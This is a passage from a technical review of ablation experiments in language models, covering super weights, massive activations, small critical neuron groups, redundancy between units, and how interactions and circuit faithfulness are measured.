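where xₖ is the activation of unit k. In layer 2, one unit has an unusually large activation, and an unusually large weight connects it to one channel. Their product is so much larger than the other terms that yⱼ is approximately wⱼₖxₖ. Setting this "super weight" to zero reduced the massive activation by 75% and ruined the model:

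| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Without the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Without the 7,000 other largest weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Without the super weight, massive activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

Some of the 7,000 other weights were larger than the super weight, so size alone doesn't explain its importance.

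Restoring the massive activation recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. Yu and colleagues infer that the super weight also acts in other ways, since it affects the same channel at every token. The recovery looks much smaller when measured by the loss, the logarithm of perplexity. Removing the super weight raised the loss from 1.74 to 7.10, and restoring the activation lowered it only to 6.58, about 10% of the way back. The 42% may also be too high, because two of the seven test scores after restoration match the intact model's to two decimal places. That is odd for a model with a perplexity of 721 and could be an error.

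To find super weights, Yu and colleagues run a single prompt and look for a layer whose output matrix has a spike in both its input and its output. The positions of the two spikes identify the weight. They set it to zero and repeat until the largest spikes have mostly gone. Most models they examined had no more than three super weights, and one had six. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions didn't change the positions of the super weights.

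### Searching other models

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal in five models, using the positions Yu and colleagues had published, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-1B, removing two weights raised perplexity 3,663-fold, from 13.09 to 47,951. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a science exam with four options per question, fell from 60.6% to 27.0%. OLMo-7B's perplexity reached 42,024, but it still scored 60.5% on the exam, down from 73.3%, which again shows that a model can keep much of its multiple-choice accuracy after damage that ruins its ability to write.

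In five other models, the researchers removed the two largest weights from the output matrices, with no measurable effect. They take this as evidence that the phenomenon is not universal, but acknowledge that ranking by size may miss weights that a search for spikes would find. The result therefore doesn't rule out super weights in these models.

Other searches did find small critical sets in some of the same models or their close relatives. One of the five was the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2, which Datta and colleagues broke by removing about 1,500 weights. They scored each weight by

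score = −w × g

where g is the slope of the loss as the weight w changes. This is a first-order estimate of how much the loss would rise if w became zero. Removing equally many weights chosen by size or slope alone did much less damage. But removing the weights with the most negative scores also broke the model, although the estimate implies that this should have lowered the loss. The score is therefore useful for finding critical weights but a poor guide to what their removal does. Most of these weights were in the last layers, while super weights are usually in early ones, so the two methods probably find different things.

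Results for another of the five models, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, also depend on how researchers search for critical units. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the model's most active channel only slightly lowered its accuracy on word problems, while the same operation reduced LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, to repeating itself. But in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026), disabling 0.0072% of the neurons in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 destroyed its abilities.

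Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, disabled neurons in two models that describe images. LLaVA-1.5 stopped producing words after losing five neurons, whereas InstructBLIP lost between 1,200 and 10,600 before it collapsed, depending on the object in the picture. These counts are hard to compare directly because the researchers ranked the neurons differently in the two models. A better search might have made InstructBLIP collapse much sooner, since its language component is a fine-tuned version of Llama-7B, in which Yu and colleagues had found a single essential weight.

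Some models seem to lack super weights. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many parallel feed-forward networks, called experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* identifies very few experts that are crucial to such models. In *language models are getting harder to kill*, a company blog post, Wesel (2025) describes searching several of these models for super weights. All had spikes that pointed to candidate weights, but removing these weights made only Qwen3-MoE incoherent. Wesel suggests that the other models spread their work more evenly because training penalizes them for overusing any expert. Nobody has tested this hypothesis directly.

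### Training only the largest weights

Subramanian and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn a task by changing only its most important weights. They trained OLMo-1B on ARC-Easy while updating only its 100 to 8,192 largest weights, and accuracy fell from 60.7% to about 25%, no better than guessing. Updating 4,096 random weights in the same output matrices, excluding the largest, raised accuracy to 64.2%.

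The researchers call all the weights in the first group super weights, but they chose them by size, and Yu and colleagues list only two super weights in this model. They also tried the random selection only once. Still, the contrast shows that changing a few thousand large weights can badly damage a model that tolerates changes to the same number of ordinary ones. Training changed more than a third of the large weights by over 10%, which the researchers think disrupted those weights' coordination with the frozen weights around them. Smaller training steps might have done less harm.

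### Small groups of critical neurons

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights for neurons whose removal is catastrophic. They added random noise to a short text 100 times and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed on average. They then set the top neuron to zero, then the top two, and so on until perplexity on that text had risen at least tenfold. This took between 3 and 45 neurons. They found the same neurons using texts of different kinds and languages, if the text had more than about ten tokens.

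The damage varied widely between models. Masking three neurons in Gemma-7B raised perplexity from 9.98 to 6 × 10²¹. Guessing evenly among all tokens would give a perplexity equal to the vocabulary size, about 256,000 for Gemma, so the masked model typically gave the correct token a far lower probability than even guessing would. A 72-billion-weight model's perplexity rose only to about 22,000, although the paper's summary mentions that model together with the increase of 20 orders of magnitude. In the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5, masking 45 neurons raised perplexity from 7.4 to 101.

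The paper's proportions are misleading because of what it counts as a neuron. It reports four neurons in Llama 3.2 1B as 6.43 × 10⁻⁸ of the total, which implies 62 million neurons, but the model has only 131,072 feed-forward units, in 16 layers of 8,192. In three Llama models of very different sizes, the implied total is about 165 times the number of outputs from all the attention and feed-forward matrices. Qin and colleagues may therefore have counted each output again at every position in a text of about 165 tokens, although they describe their standard text as 30 tokens long. Most of the critical neurons are outputs of the final matrix in a feed-forward layer, which makes them contributions to single channels and not ordinary units. The figure of "three neurons out of 1.1 billion" is therefore weak evidence of how many ordinary units a model needs.

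The researchers also masked every subset of the four critical neurons in two small models:

| Neurons masked | Llama 3.2 1B: perplexity | Llama 3.2 3B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

Testing these neurons one at a time would have missed them. Their effect on a single answer can be less abrupt. When asked for the capital of France, a 70-billion-weight model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 with one critical neuron masked, 0.46 with two and 0.000005 with all three.

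Normalization could explain the sudden collapse, though Qin and colleagues didn't test this. Suppose a token has four massive values of 500 and its other channels have a combined norm of 12.8. Removing three of the massive values cuts the token's norm ‖x‖ from about 1,000 to about 500, so the other channels only double after normalization. Removing the fourth cuts the norm to 12.8, which makes those channels another 39 times larger. In this account, each massive value partly backs up the others, and the model collapses when none is left.

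### Infrastructure or content

The units and weights whose removal is catastrophic might store information about language or the world that the model uses to choose its words. Or they might regulate the network's scale and attention so that other parts can use their own stored information. For massive activations, the evidence strongly favors the second explanation, because an average value works as well as the real one and built-in constants can replace them.

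Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, describe massive activations as implicit parameters. One or two early layers create them, and layers near the end cancel them by adding equally large values of the opposite sign. Training models with a different arrangement of normalization suppressed the massive activations without making text prediction worse. A trained model may therefore depend completely on a part that a slightly different design would not need.

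Some channels are unusually large at nearly every token. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, argue that these channels serve mainly to rescale the others. After normalization, a model multiplies each channel by a learned weight, which can be as low as 0.006 for these channels, against an average of about 1. They therefore contribute little themselves but increase the norm that divides every other channel. Training a 2-billion-weight model failed when the researchers capped activations at 100. In models that already had gates in their attention layers, adding a small learned gate after normalization to do the rescaling reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and slightly improved the loss.

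Qin and colleagues argue that their critical neurons hold semantic information. They found the same collapse at three levels of numerical precision, which rules out rounding errors as the cause but doesn't rule out that the neurons control scale. They also report that masking the neurons changed the normalization values by exactly zero in every model they checked. That result is hard to reconcile with such a large change in output, unless they recorded something that masking cannot affect. Removing one normalization layer at a time didn't prevent the collapse, but each test left all the other normalization layers in place.

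Another of their experiments points toward infrastructure. They multiplied the critical neurons' activations by different factors:

| Factor | Llama 3.3 70B: perplexity | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 5.54 | 7.97 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |

Reversing the sign of the activations did far less damage than removing them. This suggests that they mainly set the scale of the norm rather than carry information, since reversing information should be at least as harmful as deleting it. The norm depends on squared values, so a large negative activation sets the scale about as well as a large positive one. The sign still matters somewhat, since reversing it raised perplexity about 5-fold in one model and 16-fold in the other.

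The best evidence that such units carry content comes from channels in a model's last layer that have large values for most inputs. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) finds that these channels raise the scores of common words, and that the other channels can together outweigh them when a rarer word fits the context. Removing very few of them significantly affects performance. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) earlier linked similar channels in two older models, BERT and RoBERTa, to word frequency in the training text. A constant boost to common words reflects information about the language but gives none about the particular text.

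Yu and colleagues conclude that super weights, by contrast, suppress common words. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", Llama-7B gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without its super weight, the most probable next word was "the", at 9.0%. However, a model that could no longer use the context would also do best by predicting common words, so the change may result from the model's collapse and may not show what the super weight normally does.

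### Redundant in most places, fragile in a few

A network can be redundant and fragile at once because its parts contribute in different ways. Suppose a score is the sum of 1,000 equal contributions divided by a shared scale:

score = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₀₀₀) / s

Removing one contribution changes the score by 0.1%. But if removing a massive activation reduces s from 2,500 to 12.8, as in the earlier example, every contribution becomes 195 times larger. Having many similar contributions doesn't protect against this, because they all depend on s. Ordinary training never removes the activation that sets s, so it doesn't push the network to develop a backup.

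Random deletion rarely removes the units or weights whose loss is catastrophic. A weight picked at random from Llama-7B has about a one in 7 billion chance of being the super weight, and deleting a random 1% of the weights would remove it only once in 100 attempts. Critical groups are even harder to find this way. If a model collapses only when it loses all four members of a group, deleting a random 10% of the candidates will remove the whole group about once in 10,000 attempts.

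Deleting a random half of the weights would remove a given super weight half the time, but pruning methods don't remove weights at random. Wanda would almost certainly keep a super weight, because both the weight and its input are unusually large, and magnitude pruning would probably keep it too. Models therefore tolerate pruning partly because these methods keep the weights whose removal would do the most damage.

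Averaging over random trials can also hide rare failures. When Qin and colleagues masked 10 random neurons in one part of the feed-forward layers of Llama 3.2 1B, perplexity averaged 17.92 over 100 trials, the same as in the intact model. With 1,000 masked, it averaged 113, with a standard deviation of 191. Since perplexity was unlikely to fall much below 17.9, a spread this wide suggests that most trials did modest damage and a minority did a great deal of damage.

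## Removing units in groups

Removing units one at a time can miss those that back each other up, as with the OR gate in the first section. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can be unavoidable by constructing a network in which a dormant backup and an irrelevant part have the same activation, the same slope and the same effect when removed alone. No score based on these quantities can tell them apart. The two differ only once the part that the backup replaces is gone, so evidence of redundancy has to come from removing units together.

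### Measuring an interaction

Let D(A) be the damage from removing unit A alone, D(B) the damage from removing B alone, and D(A, B) the damage from removing both. Their interaction is

I(A, B) = D(A, B) − D(A) − D(B)

Suppose an output falls from 1 to 0 when both units are gone:

| How the units contribute | Damage without A | Damage without B | Damage without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
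| Either one is enough (OR gate) | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Each adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Both are needed (AND gate) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls the middle case, where the interaction is zero, an ADDER gate. A positive interaction means that losing one unit does more damage when the other is already gone, as expected if the two back each other up. A negative interaction often means that one unit processes the other's output, so losing either disrupts the same computation.

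Interactions of both signs occur in GPT-2 small. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) gave the model sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be above 32. They measured how much higher the model scored the possible endings than the impossible ones. Ablating feed-forward layer 1 lowered this difference by 0.374, ablating layer 2 lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107. The interaction is 1.107 − 0.374 − 0.517 = 0.216, so each layer partly compensates for the loss of the other. Layers 0 and 1 had an interaction of −0.286, which fits earlier evidence that layer 1 relies on what layer 0 computes.

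The interaction also depends on how we measure damage. In the three-unit network from the first section, removing two units lowers the score by exactly twice as much as removing one, so the interaction in the score is zero. The interaction is 0.41 − 0.09 − 0.09 = 0.23 in KL divergence and 1 in accuracy. A positive interaction in either of these measures can therefore come from a safety margin running out, even if no unit backs up another.

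### Too many groups to test

Six feed-forward layers of the language model Llama-3.1-8B contain 86,016 units. The number of pairs is

86,016 × 86,015 / 2 ≈ 3.7 billion

At 100 tests per second, testing every pair on a single prompt would take more than a year, and testing every group of three would take over 30,000 years. Even a search through every pair would have missed the four-neuron critical sets described earlier, because removing any two neurons from a set did little damage.

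Researchers therefore use a method that takes less computation to propose groups, and then remove only those. One such method is the greedy search that Zhou and colleagues used for each image class, but it picks each unit by the effect of removing it next, so it can overlook a pair of exact duplicates. Another method is to look for parts that are active on the same inputs.

A proposed group may turn out not to matter. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, grouped attention heads that tended to focus sharply on the same inputs, then removed each group and compared the damage with that from removing random groups of the same size. In two ordinary models with a billion weights, removing the proposed groups did more damage. In a mixture-of-experts model, the grouping looked statistically sound, but removing the group improved the model's predictions. The positive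 results also need some caution. In one, the intact model got only 1% of the test examples right, so the test could show that removing the group raised the model's loss, but not that the model lost an ability.

### Proposing groups from ten million prompts

Shilov and colleagues (2026) ran the largest search of this kind so far, in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They looked for small groups of units in Llama-3.1-8B that work together on many prompts, without deciding in advance what the groups should do.

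They first estimated how much each unit influenced the model's next word on ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. The score is

influence = |h × g|

where h is the unit's activation at the last token and g is the slope of the log probability of the model's preferred next token as h changes. This approximates the effect of setting the unit to zero, and a single forward and backward pass gives the score for every unit at once. For each prompt, they kept the five most influential units in each of the first 30 layers. As a check, they looked for 28 units in layer 18 that other researchers had linked to addition. On addition problems, 17 of the 28 were among the 40 units with the highest scores in that layer.

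A dormant backup unit has an activation of zero, so its influence score is also zero. The method is therefore much better at finding units that perform the same function together than backups that become active only when other units are removed.

Next, Shilov and colleagues built a graph linking units that were influential on the same prompts more often than expected by chance. If two units were each influential on 1% of ten million prompts, they would overlap by chance on about 1,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 32. An overlap of 1,500 would be almost 16 standard deviations above chance. The researchers kept links that were at least eight standard deviations above chance, then used the Leiden algorithm to divide the graph into groups with strong internal links. They ran it at six settings, from coarse to fine, and kept groups of up to 128 units. They set aside 17 "always on"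 units, which were influential on more than a fifth of all prompts.

Finally, they tested the groups on about ten million new prompts. Each test took place in some or all of the layers that the group spans, and set feed-forward units to zero at the last token:

| Test | Feed-forward units kept in the tested layers | Required KL divergence from the intact model |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | All except the group | At least 0.7 |
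| Sufficiency | Only the group and the always-on units | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | Only the always-on units | At least 0.7 |

The test of layer necessity checks that the tested layers matter to the model's output on a prompt. If they hardly affect it, removing nearly everything in them changes little, and any group of units would pass as sufficient.

A group has to pass all three tests on the same prompt and in the same layers. A group with a complete backup elsewhere would fail the necessity test, because removing it would change nothing. The method can reveal redundancy within a group, but it filters out redundancy between groups.

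### Six units for words after "an"

One of the groups makes the model predict a word that can follow "an". It has six units, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's top prediction is "essential", with a probability of 0.75. Without the group, the top prediction is "crucial".

Shilov and colleagues tested the group on 8,000 random prompts ending in "an". Removing the six units gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while removing six random units usually changed almost nothing. When they kept the six units and four always-on ones and removed all the other feed-forward units in those layers, the median was 0.053. Removing the six as well raised it to 3.15, which is still lower than the 4.99 from removing the six alone. Apparently, some of the other units push the model toward the wrong words when the six aren't there to outweigh them.

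The researchers then took 100 prompts on which the group had passed the tests and tried all 64 combinations of its members. In every case, the other feed-forward units in the six layers stayed at zero, apart from the four always-on ones:

| Group members kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All but those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All but those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
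| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The unit in layer 14 is the strongest of the six. When it is the only one present, it prevents most of the damage, reducing KL divergence from 4.56 to 0.68. But removing it makes almost no difference when the other five are present.

To calculate its interaction with the unit in layer 5, we first subtract the 0.06 that remains when all six are present. Removing both units therefore does 0.65 − 0.06 = 0.59 of damage. Removing either one alone does at most 0.01, so the two single removals add up to at most 0.02. The interaction is the difference, which is between 0.57 and 0.59.

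The group tolerates losing its strongest unit, and the other members must already have been contributing enough for this, rather than compensating for the loss. The strongest unit is in the last of the six layers, so removing it cannot change what the members in the five earlier layers do at that token.

Shilov and colleagues describe this as redundant voting, in which units make unequal and partly interchangeable contributions. As in the three-unit network, units whose contributions only add up could also produce such numbers. Suppose the words that fit score 8 points above those that don't, and two units supply 4 points each. With two possible answers, removing one unit gives a KL divergence of 0.016 and removing both gives 0.69. The interaction is about 0.66, although the units' contributions to the score add up. Repeating the subset test with scores instead of KL divergence would show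 whether the six units' contributions do more than add up.

### A group with one essential unit

Other groups are much less tolerant of losing a unit. Seven units in layers 23 to 27 help the model copy a name from earlier in the text. One prompt describes malware that disguises itself as a file called "Delta.exe" and ends with "should check the". The intact model continues with "Delta", but without the group it continues with "location". When Shilov and colleagues ran the same subset test on this group, removing a single unit in layer 23 raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so the other six units couldn't replace it.

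This doesn't show that the intact model would fail without that unit, because the subset test had already set nearly all the other feed-forward units in the tested layers to zero, including any that might have served as backups. The necessity test leaves the rest of the model in place, and the group passed it, but that test removes all seven units together.

For the "an" group, the same condition makes the finding of redundancy stronger in one respect, because other feed-forward units in the same layers can't be responsible for the redundancy. The attention heads and the other layers still work normally, however, and could contribute. The prompts also came from those on which the group had passed, so low KL divergence with all six units present was guaranteed. The results on 8,000 random prompts suggest that this selection didn't matter much for "an", but the copying group has no equivalent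 check.

### How much of the model the groups explain

The method's groups combined explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of the new prompts. This criterion is easy to meet because the model has 32 layers and all the untested ones work normally. A single group explained at least four layers together on 8.7% of prompts, and at least twelve on 3.3%.

Some of these successes would have happened with meaningless groups. In a smaller run with about 850,000 test prompts, Shilov and colleagues shuffled units between groups, keeping each group's size and layers the same. The shuffled groups explained 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. Shuffled groups probably pass partly because each prompt allows many attempts. A prompt counts as explained if any of thousands of groups passes in any of the layer ranges tested, and a group spanning six layers has 21 such ranges.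 A shuffled group may also contain one unit powerful enough to pass by itself.

The groups that pass tend to do simple things. A language model labeled 42% of them as completing common phrases, such as "each other", another 20% as suppressing a particular word, and only 4% as retrieving facts, copying text or doing arithmetic. The 10.3% figure is not an upper limit, because the researchers tested only the last token of each prompt and the algorithm could place a unit in only one group at each setting. They also note that the algorithm may miss groups when the data contain too few relevant prompts. Any one of the six settings alone would have covered at most 5.7%.

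### Necessary groups and necessary members

A group of units is necessary for an output if removing the whole group changes that output substantially, and a member is necessary if removing it alone does so. The "an" group is necessary, but none of its members is.

The company Goodfire gave a well-known demonstration of a necessary group. The language model Qwen3-32B correctly answered "Scar" to a riddle about the film *The Lion King*, but answered "Simba" after Goodfire removed 18 units. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many of the units in such a group are needed to change the answer. Yavuz used three smaller models and two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, Yavuz chose 12 units and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, "Who is the main character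 of The Lion King?" Twelve units have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

Overwriting all 12 units made the model prefer the answer to the first step on 28 of 32 questions, while overwriting 12 random units never did. A few of the 12 were usually enough, though. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that worked had four units in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. One unit was enough for some other questions.

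On 17 of the 28 questions, Yavuz found two subsets with no units in common that could each change the answer. This is closer to the opposite of redundancy, because the right answer depended on both subsets being undisturbed, whereas disturbing either of two redundant subsets would leave the answer unchanged. Such pairs were also more common when the model was less confident in the right answer, which suggests that many of them exist because a small disturbance is enough to change it.

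Most of the units seemed to act separately when their effects were measured by scores. The sum of the single effects accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets in a typical group, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs had an interaction clearly larger than the measurement noise. On average, changing a subset had somewhat less effect than the sum of its members' single effects. These results support the idea that the contributions of units in such groups mostly add up, like votes. However, half of the 12 units were chosen for their large effects when changed alone, and the rest for large estimated effects, so the method tends to leave out units that matter only in combination.

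In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 units of a small Qwen model to zero reduced its preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random units had almost no effect. But replacing the same 12 units' activations with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. The model seemed to need only a nearly constant signal from these units, as with massive activations. Although zeroing them reduced the model's preference for the right answer, the experiment gave no evidence that they stored anything about a particular city.

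Shilov and colleagues also used zeros, so some of their groups may be of this kind. The "an" group probably is not, because 99.7% of the 20,339 prompts on which the full group passed ended in "an". A signal that was constant on all text would probably have mattered on many other prompts too.

Several different groups may also each be sufficient for the same task. Chen and colleagues point out that a search for the smallest sufficient group will keep only one branch of each OR gate, since the other branches add nothing once one is present. The group it returns is therefore sufficient but not necessary. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives an extreme example from a task in which a language model has to choose the right name. Two subnetworks each solved the task perfectly but shared only 4.1% of their combined parts.

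### Backups that wake up and voters that don't

A positive interaction can come from compensation or from parts that were already contributing before the removal. Gong and colleagues separated these possibilities in GPT-2 small. In "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help the model choose "Mary". Removing them reduces Mary's lead over John only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight other heads, which earlier researchers had identified as backups, then increase their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

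The researchers then removed the three main heads while holding the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. Mary's lead fell by a further 0.57. This part of the protection must therefore come from the backups changing what they do.

Gong and colleagues also found a way to search for backups with fewer runs when one group is known. They removed the three main heads, then removed each of the other 141 heads in turn and measured how much more damage this did than removing the same head from the intact model. This takes about two runs per head instead of a test of every combination. The method ranked a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when they started by removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the result depended on which heads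 were removed and not just on how much the model was weakened.

Some heads labeled "backup" don't behave like backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced heads' outputs with those from sentences containing other names. Three of the four backups that most resemble the main heads had almost the same effect whether or not the main heads were working, with interactions of at most 0.02, so they are better described as voters. Once the main heads were gone, another head's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and one that normally favored the wrong name began to favor the right one.

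The amount of redundancy also varies between models doing the same task. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examined models that answer questions about images when the image conflicts with what they learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing a group of 21 attention heads changed many answers, and for 85.5% of these, removing any single head was not enough to change the answer. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Removing a single head shifted the scores by 0.2 to 1.7 points even when the answer stayed the same, which is consistent with the heads' contributions adding up.

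*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) reports a similar contrast in models that make sign errors in mathematics. In three of five models, removing a chosen set of feed-forward layers reduced the wrong sign's lead over the correct one by 0.9 to 7.1 points, more than removing any of 40 random sets did. Removing a single layer never reduced the lead by more than 0.63 points outside Llama, but removing one Llama layer reduced it by as much as 3.46.

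The effect of removing units together can vary even between networks of identical design. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained ten small transformers to sort numbers, changing only the random seed, and removed parts that had large gradients but seemed unimportant when removed alone. Removing one of these parts lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing all of them from a model lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times more than the individual results predict, but that compares the joint loss with the average loss from one part, not with the sum. With about 3.5 such attention heads per model, the joint loss was probably closer to four times the sum. In one model, removing all of these parts lowered accuracy from 73% to zero, although removing them one at a time had not lowered it on average. In another, removing one lowered accuracy by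 9 points on average, and removing them all lowered it by only 14.

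## What follows for explanations built on a few units

A network may use a unit that it can lose without harm, and a small group of units that can do a task without the others may be only part of the mechanism. Removal experiments alone cannot rule out either possibility, but further tests can often supply the missing evidence. Researchers also disagree about whether units are the right parts to study at all, a dispute that intensified again in 2026.

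### When removing a unit changes nothing

A unit can contribute a lot to a network's output even if removing it changes nothing. For example, removing the strongest of the six units that favor words after "an" had no effect, because the other five were enough without it.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also usually had to change many units before a language model recalled a fact incorrectly, so testing one unit at a time would have found little. Yet these units generally represented concepts related to the fact. They examined what each unit adds to the model's running total as well as what activates it. For example, one unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, the Gospel of John and the password-cracking program John the Ripper. An automated description of when this unit activates doesn't mention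 John.

A unit's direct contribution shows that the unit does something, but not that the answer depends on it, since later layers may not use that contribution or may cancel it. To show that a unit does nothing, researchers would need to find that its activation is zero on all relevant inputs, or that removing it has no effect even when its likely backups are missing. Removing other units at random is a poor test for backups because it rarely removes all of them when there are several. It is better to identify and remove the likely backups, and to measure scores or KL divergence as well as accuracy.

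### When no single unit matters much

If a network can do without any one of its units, its behavior may seem too widely spread for a small group of units to explain. This argument is valid if contributions to a score add up and no unit supplies more than 1% of the score, because any group that supplies the whole score must then have at least 100 units.

The calculation doesn't work for measures where the effects of removing single units don't add up to the effect of removing the whole group. In the "an" group, removing any one unit did only about 0.2% as much damage, measured by KL divergence, as removing all six. The calculation would therefore imply a group of more than 400 units, although six were enough.

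The remedy is to search for groups of units and test them, though a failed search is weak evidence that no small group exists. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* points out that the scores may not identify the right units, or the algorithm may fail to group them. A curve showing how well the best group found at each size preserves the behavior would be more informative. If even the best group of 1,000 units preserved very little, a short explanation would be unlikely, although a better search might still find one.

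In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire ran a related test on all of a model's predictions at once. For each token, they kept the most active 7.8% of the units in the selected experts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

In reply, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many units 23 models needed to stay within the same 2.9% limit. Larger models needed a smaller share of their units, but a larger number of them:

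| Model family | Sizes compared (weights) | Units needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

These figures are upper limits. The most active units aren't always the ones that affect the prediction most, so a better selection might need fewer. But nobody could read an explanation with 286,000 parts, especially if the parts change from token to token.

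*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) accounts for a grammatical behavior in Llama 3.1 8B with only about 200 units. This is compatible with distributed redundancy because the 200 units had to preserve only the difference between the scores of two verb forms, such as "is" and "are", which is much easier than preserving a whole prediction. The study also kept the other units at their average activations instead of setting them to zero, so the 200 units didn't have to replace any constant signals that the others supplied.

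### When a small group is enough

A subnetwork that can perform a task on its own may not be the mechanism that the intact network uses. Two subnetworks that each solved the same naming task perfectly shared only 4.1% of their combined parts, so at most one of them could be the complete mechanism.

Arora and colleagues used two metrics that help with this problem. They gave the model the beginnings of sentences, such as "The parents" or "The athlete that the managers", and recorded m, the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the incorrect one. They ranked the units in the feed-forward layers (MLPs) by their estimated effect on m, using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns, and tested the highest-ranked units on 40 new pairs. The metrics are

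faithfulness = [m(group) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

completeness = [m(all except group) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

The words in parentheses identify the units that work normally, while the others stay at their average activations. Faithfulness measures how much of the behavior the group preserves without the other units, and completeness measures how much the other units preserve without the group. An ideal group has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The name "completeness" is confusing because a lower number means a more complete group.

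Suppose a behavior depends on units A and B, and a researcher proposes A alone as the explanation:

| How the units contribute | Faithfulness of A | Completeness of A | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Each adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When either unit is enough, A has perfect faithfulness, so that metric does not reveal B. B can be detected with completeness, because the behavior survives without A. If contributions are additive, the two metrics sum to 1, because the group and the remaining units divide the total between them. A sum above 1 suggests that the group and the remaining units can partly replace each other.

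With about 200 MLP units, both metrics were nearly ideal. The model has 32 layers of 14,336 MLP units, so 200 is less than 0.05% of the total, even though Arora and colleagues counted a unit separately at each position in the sentence. This is strong evidence that the remaining MLP units held no complete backup. It gives little information about the attention layers, which weren't among the candidates and kept working in every condition.

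Completeness can still miss backup units. Suppose the output needs unit D and either A or E. The group containing D and A has a faithfulness of 1, and removing both gives a completeness of 0, but only because nothing can replace D. The group gets perfect scores on both measures although it leaves out E, which can replace A. Removing only A from the full network would reveal the omission, because the output would survive. Researchers should therefore also remove parts of a proposed group and check that each removal does the same damage in the full network as when only the group is working.

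A group that passes these tests is still only a list of parts, and an account of the mechanism also has to describe how those parts work together. Some groups may carry out successive steps, while others may repeat one simple step in several layers. To reach a faithfulness of over 80%, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections among 1,000 candidate units, far too many for a person to follow.

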